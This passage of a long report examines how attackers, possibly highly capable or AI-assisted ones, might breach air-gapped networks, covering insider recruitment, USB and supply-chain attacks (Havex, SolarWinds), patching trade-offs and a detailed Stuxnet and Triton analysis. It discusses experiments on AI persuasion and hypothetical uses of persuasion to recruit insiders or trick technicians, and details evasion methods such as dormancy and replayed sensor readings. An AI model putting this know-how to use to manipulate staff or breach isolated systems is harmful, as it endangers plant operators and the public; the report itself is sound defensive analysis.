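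Recruiting a cleared employee is much harder than winning these arguments. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked to a stranger for 10 to 14 minutes and had at most £1 to lose. An employee who agrees to spy risks prison and must stay willing until the job is done. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy debates, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But a real recruiter would keep talking to the target, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

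Recruiters also use different methods from debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more than model size or tailoring to the individual, although one study found a clear benefit from tailoring. Facts about policy are unlikely to sway someone who is vulnerable because of debt and loneliness, so it is uncertain how far an advantage in argument would carry over to recruitment.

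A persuasive attacker may do better by asking for something smaller. For example, someone posing as an equipment maker's support desk could ask a technician to carry a diagnostic program to an isolated machine. The technician would think this was part of the job and would risk a reprimand at most. Nobody in these experiments faced such a request, though its stakes are closer to those of giving away a pound than to those of committing treason.

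The number of people with access limits both approaches. If an approach works on one person in a thousand, an attacker who tries a thousand people has a 63% chance of at least one success. If only 50 people can reach the isolated machines, the chance is about 5%, and any of them might report the attempt. A site can therefore protect itself against a persuasive attacker by giving fewer people access, even if it cannot make any of them harder to persuade.

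### Controls on drives and carriers

Port blocking stops a machine from accepting USB drives, either through a software setting or by filling or removing the ports. A setting that blocks only storage depends on each device identifying itself correctly, but *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (2015) explains that USB devices report their identity and capabilities without authentication. In 2014 researchers showed that an attacker could reprogram a drive's built-in software so that the computer treats it as a keyboard, which a storage-only block allows. Removing the ports avoids this problem, but staff still need a way to bring in updates, which creates pressure for exceptions.

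Some sites accept only registered drives, which the computer recognises by details such as the serial number. This keeps out a stick found in the car park. But a malicious device can report a registered drive's serial number, because nothing authenticates it. A genuine registered drive can also pick up malware from an infected computer on the connected side and stay on the register. The counterfeit drives in Japan might well have qualified for a register, since the force used them for nearly a year.

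At a scanning station, staff check a drive on a separate computer before taking it further. Antivirus software mainly detects known malware, and the antivirus check in Japan missed the infected drives. CIRCL (2014), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, presented a device that converts documents from an untrusted stick into a readable format on a clean one. The device does not depend on recognising malware, and neither the original file nor the original stick has to reach the protected machine. This suits reports and spreadsheets but not software updates, which must arrive unaltered. The station is also a target, because an attacker who infects it may reach every drive that passes through.

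A write-once disc has no electronics that could pose as a keyboard, and malware cannot add files to it once it has been finalized. GoldenJackal's malware depended on a round trip, which such a disc would have prevented because the isolated computer could not have written data to it for the return journey. The disc can still deliver any malware written to it before it was finalized. If the isolated computer can write to blank discs, an insider can also copy data out, as Manning did, so the computer needs a read-only drive.

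A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to be present whenever anyone moves data. This makes theft by a lone insider much harder, and an attacker who relies on recruiting insiders has to recruit two people instead of one. The rule is less effective against someone who carries malware unknowingly, because a second person is no more likely to notice that a drive is infected. It also fails when the second person signs the form without watching, which is most likely where transfers are frequent and the two colleagues trust each other.

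## Updates, patches and other data that isolated networks must import

Controls on drives do little to stop malware inside a file that the site wanted to import. Byres pointed out that even a disconnected plant needs patches and antivirus signatures (descriptions of known malware). Isolated networks also take in new vendor software, configuration files, maintenance engineers' laptops and replacement parts, which contain their own software. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) describes updating firmware (a device's built-in software) on an isolated network as an ordinary use of portable media.

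An attacker who corrupts one of these imports at its source can use the staff's access without persuading anyone on site, because procedures require staff to bring in the import, and the malware comes with it.

### One patch, from vendor to isolated machine

When a vendor fixes a flaw in the program that engineers use to set up a plant's controllers, the site relies on many people and computers to get the patch running on an isolated machine.

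| Step | Whom or what the site trusts |
|---|---|
| Programmers write the fix, using some code from other suppliers | The programmers and those suppliers |
| A build server turns the source code into a program | The server and anyone who can log in to it |
| The vendor signs the program | Whoever controls the signing key and decides what to sign |
| The vendor puts the file on its website | The web server, unless customers check the signature |
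| An employee downloads and checks the file | The employee, the connected computer and its copy of the vendor's public key |
| A carrier takes the file across on a disc or drive | The carrier, the disc or drive, and the computer that wrote to it |
| An administrator installs the patch | Everyone and everything above, because installers usually get full control of the machine |

The site controls only the last three steps. For the earlier ones, it depends heavily on the vendor's digital signature. To sign a file, the vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and processes it with a private key that only the vendor should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it. The signature protects the file on the website, during the download and on the drive, but not on the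 build server.

### Trusted sources that delivered malware

In 2013 and 2014, a hacking group planted altered installers on the websites of companies that supply industrial equipment. The installers contained Havex, malware that gave the attackers remote access to customers' computers. ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, counted at least three affected vendors but did not name them.

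Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* lists three vendors that distributed software infected with Havex. MESA Imaging, a Swiss maker of industrial cameras, offered an infected driver for six weeks. eWON, a Belgian provider of remote maintenance, offered an infected installer for ten days, and customers downloaded 250 copies. MB Connect Line, a German maker of industrial routers, had infected files on its site for a week.

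The attackers broke into the websites of eWON and MB Connect Line, so customers could have detected the altered files if the vendors had signed the originals and the customers had checked the signatures. ICS-CERT advised vendors to sign their code, or at least to publish hashes. A hash on the same website as the file offers less protection, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

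In indictments unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors accused three Russian intelligence officers of running the campaign. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators put malware on more than 17,000 devices. That figure doesn't show how many devices the altered installers infected, because it includes infections by other methods. The security company F-Secure found that Havex also spread through spam email and exploit kits, which attack a visitor's browser.

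None of these accounts identifies an isolated network that Havex reached. Two of the three vendors sold products for remote access, so many of their customers probably had connected sites. Havex also downloaded additional modules from a server, including one that mapped the control equipment on a network. It could not have downloaded that module on an isolated machine. Attackers who expected an air gap could have included the module in the installer, and the module might then have done damage by accident. ICS-CERT found that the module intermittently crashed several common programs for exchanging data between industrial systems, although it had no function for changing the equipment.

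In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, the company's program for monitoring computer networks, before the company signed them. Customers who checked the signatures therefore found them valid. *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, an emergency directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal agencies, explains that the attackers had long had covert access to the process that built Orion. CISA attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

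FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the code then stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days before looking for antivirus and analysis tools. If it found none that the attackers wanted to avoid, it tested for a network connection by looking up one of SolarWinds' internet addresses. It contacted the attackers' server for commands only after these checks.

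In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) wrote that the update had potentially exposed nearly 18,000 organisations and that the attackers had broken into far fewer. It agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, and it saw no further exploitation at some victims that had such firewalls. An air gap should have had the same effect, because the malware's address lookup would have failed even if an administrator had carried the update across by hand.

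It is not publicly known whether anyone carried it across. The published accounts deal with connected networks, and CISA's directive did not apply to national security systems or those of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, where isolated networks are most common.

The SolarWinds malware could do little on an isolated network because it was designed to steal data and relied on a human operator for each decision. Code written to wipe every disk on a certain date would have arrived with the same valid signature and needed no outside connection.

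Attackers can also alter hardware on its way to the customer. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal article from 2010 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) described its staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants and sending the equipment on to its destination. A software signature does not cover an added chip, but somebody has to open the box to install one. An attacker with more intelligence but no more physical access would have to corrupt the product remotely, through the manufacturer's computers.

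### The patching dilemma

A site cannot fully check code it did not write, so any import may carry an attack. Refusing imports is also risky, because the software already on the machines has flaws. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes, and any machine without the patch remains vulnerable.

Refusing patches leaves an isolated network exposed to attacks that arrive through other imports. A working site also accepts configuration files, laptops, and project files for its controllers, and any of these could bring in code that exploits an unpatched flaw. Stuxnet, for example, infected controller project files. The site therefore has to weigh the risk of importing a patch against the risk that a later import will exploit the flaw the patch would have fixed.

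Official guidance leans towards patching. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, warns of "self-established obsolescence", when an operator leaves a device with known flaws by choosing not to update it. It advises operators to treat obsolete products as untrusted and to use network barriers around them as a temporary measure until the products can be replaced. The American *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) treats patching more as a trade-off with uptime and safety.

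Whether a site should install updates depends on how much else it imports, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose it installs 12 updates a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying malware that works in isolation. The updates then add a risk of about 0.12% a year. Suppose also that its other imports have a 2% chance of bringing in malware each year, and that a quarter of such malware relies on flaws the updates would have fixed. Refusing the updates then adds a risk of 0.5% a year, so the site should install them. If the site restricts its other imports enough to cut the 2% to 0.2%, refusing the updates adds only 0.05% and becomes the safer choice.

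A more intelligent attacker would increase both risks by breaking into more vendors and exploiting known flaws more reliably. Such an attacker would also find flaws that no vendor knows about and no patch fixes. The case for patching is therefore weaker against the most capable attackers, but it remains strong against ordinary malware, which may be what reached the Japanese army's isolated computers.

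Refusing a patch makes most sense for a machine that does one job and receives no other files. It also makes sense when the flaw is in a feature the machine does not use, or can be exploited only over a network connection the machine lacks. In a plant, a patch the equipment's maker has not tested may be more dangerous than the flaw, because a controller that stops at the wrong moment can injure people.

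Sometimes the source of an update is itself suspect. In December 2020, CISA told federal agencies to wait for its guidance before using any forthcoming SolarWinds patch to reinstall Orion. Customers who had skipped the affected versions never received the malicious code they contained.

### What each check on an import establishes

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the code is safe, or that the signer knew what was in it. SolarWinds signed a file containing the attackers' code on 24 March 2020. If a vendor revokes a stolen key, isolated machines will go on accepting it until someone imports the revocation. NIST also recommends checking hashes when files travel between a plant's owner and the integrator, the firm that assembles its control system. That check can reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made earlier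 on the integrator's own computers.

**Staged testing** means installing an update on a spare machine, then on a few less important ones, before installing it on the rest. It is good at finding updates that break things, which can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed what Microsoft estimated to be about 8.5 million Windows computers.

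Testing is worse at finding deliberately hidden code. A one-week trial would have missed the SolarWinds malware, which stayed dormant for longer than that. A longer trial on a machine with no network might have missed it too, because the malware contacted its operators only after finding a connection. Testers could have done better by setting the clock forward and simulating an internet connection. But an attacker who knows the target well can write code that acts only on the target's equipment, and such code may pass any test on a different machine.

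A **reproducible build** is one in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild an update and compare the result with the vendor's version. This could have exposed the SolarWinds attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the attackers' tool swapped in an altered source file only while the build server was compiling Orion. A rebuild from the unaltered source would have produced a different file. Rebuilding would not help if an attacker had changed the source code itself, since every rebuild would contain the same malicious code. It also requires access to the source, which industrial vendors rarely give to customers.

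**Delayed import** gives other people time to discover a problem. In every case where Netresec gives the length of exposure for a Havex installer, a site that waited two months after downloading it and then compared it with the vendor's current version would have seen a mismatch. SolarWinds would have required a much longer delay, because nearly nine months passed between when the file was signed in March and FireEye's report on 13 December. A site that waited that long would also have missed fixes for newly published flaws in the meantime.

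Waiting to import an update works only if any malware in it does something noticeable on other customers' networks. An attack that activates only at one isolated site could remain undiscovered however long that site waits. Long delays also make antivirus signatures much less useful, because new malware keeps appearing.

Outside experts can inspect an update directly, but even a clean result leaves some doubt. The NSA examined the repaired version of Orion and confirmed that the malicious code was gone. CISA still warned that the attackers had probably learned enough about Orion's source code to find other flaws in it.

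### How exceptions accumulate

These checks take time, and so does carrying discs. The NCSC guidance lists efficiency, real-time analysis, predictive maintenance and remote monitoring among the reasons operators connect their plants. A vendor who can log in remotely can fix a fault without sending a technician, and the plant loses less production. This benefit is immediate, while the extra risk from any one connection is usually small and nobody notices it until something goes wrong.

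A series of reasonable decisions can therefore end a network's isolation, and in the South Korean military's case one forgotten connection was enough. A site that approves four temporary links a year and forgets to remove one of them each year will have ten leftover links after a decade, close to the average of 11 direct connections that Sean McGurk reported to Congress.

Under the NCSC guidance, operators should write a business case for every connection, stating why it is necessary, what an attacker could do with it, whether the plant will come to depend on it, and which senior person is responsible for the risk. The guidance also recommends enabling connections only while someone needs them. It notes that staff may switch off some monitoring alerts during maintenance, so the security team must know when to switch them back on. An expiry date on each approval would help with forgotten links.

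In May 2026 CISA began asking operators of critical infrastructure, through its CI Fortify initiative, to prepare to deliver essential services in isolation for weeks or even months, according to SecurityWeek. TechInformed reports that they would have to manage without reliable internet access, vendors or service providers. The law firm Crowell points out that operators also need to find any recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers or business networks. A plant that cannot reinstall its software without contacting a licensing server may have to reconnect during an attack. Rehearsing the disconnection is a good way to find such dependencies, because it shows what stops working without outside connections.

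A disconnected network still needs outside help. The NCSC guidance suggests that supplier contracts may need to allow a switch from remote support to in-person visits. A visiting engineer will probably bring a laptop, and the guidance's example of contamination is an infected laptop connected to a production network. A plant that disconnects during an attack may therefore admit more outside laptops when it most needs to keep malware out.

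## How Stuxnet reached and damaged Natanz

Stuxnet probably reached Natanz at least partly on engineers' laptops, like the one in the NCSC's example. Natanz is the underground plant where Iran enriches uranium, and its control systems had no direct internet connection. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, though neither government has admitted it. Its two main versions damaged the plant's centrifuges in different ways. They also travelled differently, which gives some idea of how much physical access the attackers had at each stage.

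### A plant that expected breakdowns

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier form of uranium gathers near the wall. The gas closer to the centre is slightly richer in the lighter form, which reactors and bombs need. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at stage 10, the feed stage.

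*To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, is the most detailed account of the attack. It describes Iran's IR-1 centrifuge as an obsolete European design that Iran could never run reliably. Iran put up with constant failures because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

A protection system kept the plant running when centrifuges failed. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, three fast valves closed and cut it off from its neighbours. If too many centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in the others rose, and an exhaust valve released the excess. The early version of Stuxnet attacked the Siemens controllers that ran this system.

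### Closing the valves

In November 2007 an unidentified person submitted this early version to a public malware-scanning service, where nobody recognised it for more than five years. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues described it in *Stuxnet 0.5* in 2013 and found that its control servers dated from November 2005.

The 2007 version travelled inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens program that engineers use to set up controllers. When an engineer opened an infected project, the malware infected the computer and then any project files on drives plugged into it. The malware exploited a flaw in Step 7 but none in Windows, and it could not infect a computer without Step 7. Langner thinks someone may instead have installed the malware directly on an engineer's portable computer.

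Before attacking, the malware checked that it was in the right place by reading the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors. It looked for modules numbered A21 to A28, 15 stages, and the right number of centrifuges in each stage. McDonald and colleagues found that it accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges, perhaps because the attackers did not know which one the plant used.

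The malware then waited about a month for the plant to settle into steady operation. One condition for attacking was that at least one cascade had run for more than 35 days, or that all the cascades together had run for more than 297 days. Once all the conditions were met, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms during the attack.

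The malware closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of up to six cascades. It left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out at either end. The attack stopped when the pressure near the feed stage reached about five times its expected value, or after about two hours.

The exhaust valves would normally have released this pressure. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the exhaust controllers read any pressure as normal. Researchers still disagree about part of the mechanism. McDonald and colleagues describe a set of "auxiliary valves" that control the flow into and out of the stages, but Langner's company, The Langner Group, maintains that the first fifteen of these valves are the exhaust valves.

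The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that a fivefold rise in pressure could cause solid uranium compound to start building up on the spinning rotor and unbalance it. The gas at a rotor's wall is normally at about 20 to 30 torr, so a fivefold rise would bring it to 100 to 150 torr. It turns solid at about 130 torr, roughly a sixth of ordinary air pressure.

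### Changing the speed

The next known version, from June 2009, attacked different controllers, which set the speed of the rotors. An IR-1 normally spins at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet raised this to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up over a total of 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds in between and can break each time it passes through one of them.

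Langner found that Stuxnet replayed the 21 seconds of recorded readings only during the valve attack, although many accounts describe the replay as part of the speed attack. The speed attack instead suspended the controller's normal program. Any screen showing rotor speeds would have kept displaying the last normal values, which operators expected to be constant anyway.

This attack was much cruder than the one on the valves. Langner thinks experienced engineers would sooner or later have noticed that a controller's program had stopped for up to an hour. Staff could even have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

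It is not clear why the attackers changed methods. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the valve attack had not fully achieved its goals. That attack was fragile because it depended on the exact layout of the cascades, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages. Langner suggests that new people had taken over the operation and cared less about staying hidden.

### Spreading without a courier

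The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB drives, and infected computers that did not have Step 7. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly. Alternatively, other contractors may have looked after the speed controls, and the attackers may never have had direct access to them.

Langner's inference is plausible because a worm that copies itself widely is easier to discover, a risk the attackers had previously avoided. But the code is the only evidence for it. The attackers may have had a courier all along and wanted to reach more machines, and Langner notes that a spreading worm could also have revealed secret nuclear sites to them.

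The security company Symantec counted four Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited before Microsoft had patched them. At least two had already appeared elsewhere. Another piece of malware had used the shortcut-file flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of the flaw in Windows' printing service in April 2009. The attackers may have found both flaws themselves or learned of them from others.

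The attackers also stole digital certificates from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept parts of the malware as legitimate drivers. The June 2009 version neither used signed drivers nor exploited the shortcut-file flaw. The Realtek signature dates from January 2010, and the shortcut-file exploit first appeared in the March 2010 version. The worm was therefore spreading by itself months before it had its best tools for doing so. The attackers may have added them because the 2009 version had not reached enough controllers.

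The attackers could send new code but had little other control. An infected computer with internet access could download an updated version of Stuxnet. Once one updated copy had reached an isolated network, for instance on a USB drive, computers there could copy the update from one another.

### Five companies outside the plant

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used their logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones. The initial infections occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

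Symantec did not name the five companies, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did, after the Russian security company analysed more than 2,000 files of its own. Foolad Technic and Behpajooh, both in Isfahan, build industrial automation systems, and Control-Gostar Jahed does similar work. Neda Industrial Group was on a US sanctions list. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, which Kaspersky calls the main manufacturer of the IR-1 centrifuge, though it might have been another firm, Kala Naft.

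These companies' engineers would have been useful carriers. Langner describes contractors as easier targets than the plant, with legitimate access to it. They would eventually take their laptops and USB drives past the guards and connect them to the plant's most important systems. Kaspersky notes that Stuxnet collected information about Step 7 projects, so the firms may also have been valuable for their files.

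The worm infected its first computer at Foolad Technic about 12 hours after the attackers compiled it. Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a USB drive, because a drive could not have travelled from the attackers to Isfahan so quickly. If so, the attackers reached the company remotely. However, Symantec warns that a wrongly set clock or a time zone difference could have distorted the logged times. An accomplice in Isfahan could also have downloaded the file and put it on a drive.

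An infected USB stick does seem to have started the infection at the fifth company. Symantec concluded that someone had plugged the same stick into three computers there on one day in May 2010. The attackers may therefore have infected some firms remotely and relied on a person at others.

The logs don't show how Stuxnet got into Natanz. Neither company has published a chain of infections that ends there, and an isolated computer at the site could not have reported its infection over the internet. The worm probably came in through a contractor, given the choice of victims, but researchers have not identified the laptop or drive that carried it.

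The same logs cast doubt on the popular story that Stuxnet became public because a programming error let it escape from Natanz in 2010. In that story, an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller and later took the laptop online. Langner says this is technically impossible because an infected controller contained only the sabotage code and nothing that could infect a computer.

The recorded infections began outside Natanz, so Stuxnet did not have to escape from the plant to spread. It also infected the networks of contractors' other customers, and other contractors carried it onward from there, some using remote connections that joined private networks in different countries. In April 2010 it passed from Behpajooh to a network that Kaspersky thinks belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. By July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.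 Symantec estimated in September that about 100,000 computers were infected, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

Kaspersky still blames "errors or design flaws" for Stuxnet's worldwide spread. The attackers may well have misjudged how far it would spread, but they clearly expected some spread. Stuxnet sent them the addresses of infected computers, and each copy on a USB drive deleted itself after three infections, which would have slowed it down.

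Luck probably mattered too. The March 2010 version, which the attackers planted only at Behpajooh, accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. They planted a nearly identical version at the same company less than two months later, and it spread much less. The samples are incomplete, so the real difference may be smaller.

### The reported agents inside

The company logs begin in 2009, so they don't show how the 2007 version reached Natanz. Two newspaper investigations reported that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, supplied an agent, but their accounts differ on who he was and what he carried.

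Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *Revealed* that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied crucial data for developing Stuxnet and later brought it in on a USB drive. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*, he either put it onto the plant's systems himself or infected another engineer's computer. The Dutch technology magazine Computable dates the delivery to September 2007, two months before someone submitted the early version to the scanning service.

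The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* attributes this account to four intelligence sources. The account fits the 2007 code, which could spread only through Step 7 files or direct installation. But anyone familiar with the published analysis of that code could have told a story that fitted it.

In January 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, revised the account and named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that *de Volkskrant* had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services.

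One source said Stuxnet came in on a water pump that van Sabben installed at Natanz, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility*. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". An engineer installing a pump might have carried the malware on a laptop or in an infected project file, but that is a guess. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified.

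Other parts of the 2024 account are also uncertain. It suggests that van Sabben may not have known what he was planting. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes researcher Wouter Scherpenisse as saying nobody can say for certain that the AIVD took an active part. On 18 January 2024, the intelligence committee of the Dutch House of Representatives discussed with two ministers what it called the alleged involvement and saw no reason to ask further questions, which neither confirms nor refutes the story.

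Modderkolk worked on both investigations, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. There is one earlier hint that the Dutch had someone in Iran. *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (Lewis, 2008) quoted a report in the newspaper *De Telegraaf* that the AIVD had recalled an agent who had infiltrated Iranian industry. That operation involved missile parts, not centrifuges, but the report appeared nearly two years before anyone publicly identified Stuxnet.

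If van Sabben did deliver the malware, his death might fit Langner's inference about lost access. DutchNews.nl and Computable both put it two years after the 2007 mission, which would be around 2009, when Stuxnet began to spread by itself. SecurityWeek, however, says he died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack. A recalled agent or a move to different contractors would explain the change in how Stuxnet spread equally well.

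### Testing on real centrifuges

Langner argues that code this complicated could not have worked without thorough tests, and that the tests needed a complete IR-1 cascade running on real uranium hexafluoride. Engineers can use an empty centrifuge to check whether a command closes a valve or changes a motor's speed, but they need gas in the centrifuge to see what happens to a rotor when the gas presses harder on its wall.

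The Institute for Science and International Security's analysis supports him on this point. Its analysts found that what would happen to the 110 centrifuges with closed valves was not well understood, because this does not occur in normal operation. They thought that gas trapped in a spinning centrifuge might overheat and cause damage, but they could not be sure without a test, which could have answered the question directly.

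*The New York Times* reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear complex, on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. In June 2012 it reported that the United States had also run tests at its national laboratories, using centrifuges that Libya surrendered with its weapons programme in 2003. Both reports relied largely on unnamed officials and experts. The accounts are believable partly because Libya bought its centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had also supplied Iran's design.

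### How much damage

Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so every damage estimate depends on indirect evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the valve attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18%, if those in the feed stage survived, and up to a third of the cascade if they did not.

When Natanz first started operating, as many as 20% of its centrifuges did crash. The institute noted the similarity but added that incompetent operation could have had the same result. In inspectors' data, it also found signs of trouble in 2007 and a sharp drop in output per centrifuge in late 2008 and early 2009. It concluded that the valve attack might have contributed to these problems, but called this conclusion preliminary.

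The speed attack left clearer evidence, because Iran removed many centrifuges at once and international inspectors recorded the removals. The usual estimate, also given by Erasmus School of Law, is that about a thousand were destroyed. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts the number at around 2,000. Since IR-1 centrifuges also failed without sabotage, even an exact count of removals would not show how many Stuxnet had broken.

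Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from almost nothing to several years. Langner estimates two years. He doubts that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have achieved more, because Iran had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010.

He concludes that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. During the speed attack they left the protection system working, although they already had code that could disable it. The Institute for Science and International Security instead concludes from the change of method that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could. Both may be right if the attackers wanted heavier losses that still looked like accidents.

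### Where the effort went

Some of the work mainly required ingenuity. The attackers misused features that Siemens had deliberately built in to take over a controller while its normal program appeared to run. They also had to find or recognise exploitable flaws in Windows and choose contractors through which the worm was likely to reach the plant. Skilled people could do all of this from a desk, although Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

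Information about the plant was harder to gather remotely. Langner worked out much of its layout from Iranian television footage and from photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. But the valve attack already existed in 2007, so the attackers had other sources. The details may have come from an agent or from stolen design documents. Langner thinks the attackers also drew on experts who had spent years sabotaging equipment on its way to Iran.

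It is unclear whether stealing the certificates required physical access. Symantec suggested that someone might have entered both Realtek's and JMicron's offices to steal them, because the offices were close to each other, but it labelled this speculation. A remote intruder could also have stolen the certificates if the companies kept them on connected computers.

Other steps needed people, equipment and time as well as skill. Somebody had to carry each version into the plant, knowingly or not, and the tests needed a working cascade and a supply of uranium gas. More than three years passed between the registration of the control servers and the speed attack, and the valve attack could begin only after the plant had run steadily for weeks.

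One of *de Volkskrant*'s sources said Hayden had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at one to two billion dollars, though two security researchers told SecurityWeek they doubted it. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker willing to be noticed could have avoided much of that expense, and perhaps some of the testing, because smashing a centrifuge takes less precision than making it wear out early.

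## What an attacker cannot learn about an isolated target

Building Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of Natanz as well as skill, and at least some of that knowledge probably came from an agent or stolen documents. This suggests one reason an air gap might hold even against a far more intelligent attacker. A precise attack requires facts about its target, and even a very intelligent attacker cannot deduce some of them from outside, just as nobody can deduce a stranger's telephone number. An intruder on a connected network could find these facts by trying things and watching the results, but isolation removes that feedback.

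The argument is sound for some attacks, but it covers fewer of them than it seems to.

### Flooding a tank

In 2017, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi named this kind of knowledge "process comprehension" in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They defined it as an understanding of the physical and computing components that keep a plant delivering its service safely. To show how much of it an attack requires, they planned one against a small model waterworks in a laboratory. The aim was to move water from one tank to another until the second overflowed, without the operators noticing. They assumed the attacker was already on the network.

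The attack consists of starting one pump and opening one valve. But the attacker has to know where the controller's memory holds the switches for them, and that the pump and valve respond to such commands only in manual mode. The attacker also has to keep the operators' screen showing a normal water level. A second sensor on the first tank has its own wire to the unit that reports to a remote control centre. An attacker who deceived the local screen but did not know about this wire could set off an alarm at the centre. Engineers sometimes add such wires only because two devices cannot exchange data.

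No single record contains everything the attacker needs:

| Record | What an attacker can learn from it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' project file for the controller | The program, with comments and descriptions | Mechanical parts that the controller does not operate |
| Program copied from the controller itself | The same program | All the comments, descriptions and names |
| Configuration of the operators' screen | What staff can see and change | Anything that staff check by other means |
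| Piping diagram | Equipment, sizes and mechanical safeguards | Changes since someone drew it |
| Captured network traffic | Normal readings, and how often devices exchange them | Which sensor each number comes from |

Green and colleagues say that matching these pieces to one another is one of the most time-consuming tasks. An attacker may also need to know how people would react. Green and colleagues mention an attack in Ukraine in which the attackers blocked a call centre's phone lines so that the public could not report problems. They conclude that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption that staff detect immediately.

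An air gap around the plant does not necessarily protect its project files and diagrams, which are often on engineers' laptops and backup servers. Contractors may keep copies too. Only the network traffic and the controller's own copy of the program have to be behind the gap. An owner who isolates the plant but leaves its drawings on the office network loses much of the benefit of isolation.

### Triton

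In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia over its network. They had far better access than an air gap would allow, but they still made a mistake about the plant. A safety controller intervenes only when something goes wrong, such as the pressure getting too high, and then shuts the plant down. Disabling it can therefore turn a fault into an accident. The attackers' malware, Triton, communicated with the controllers in a protocol that their manufacturer had never published. A physical key switch should have prevented reprogramming, but someone had left it in the programming position.

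The US Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack in an indictment unsealed in 2022. It says the malware caused a fault that made the safety system shut the plant down twice. The controller's redundant processors had compared their copies of the program and found a mismatch. FireEye, which investigated, thought the attackers had caused the shutdowns by accident while preparing to do physical damage. The investigation then exposed the malware.

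Triton supports the argument that missing knowledge limits attackers, because its attackers failed despite having skill and a live connection. Against an air-gapped target, they might have had only one try and never learned why it failed. But their mistake did stop production, so the attack would have succeeded if that had been their only goal.

### What can be deduced from outside

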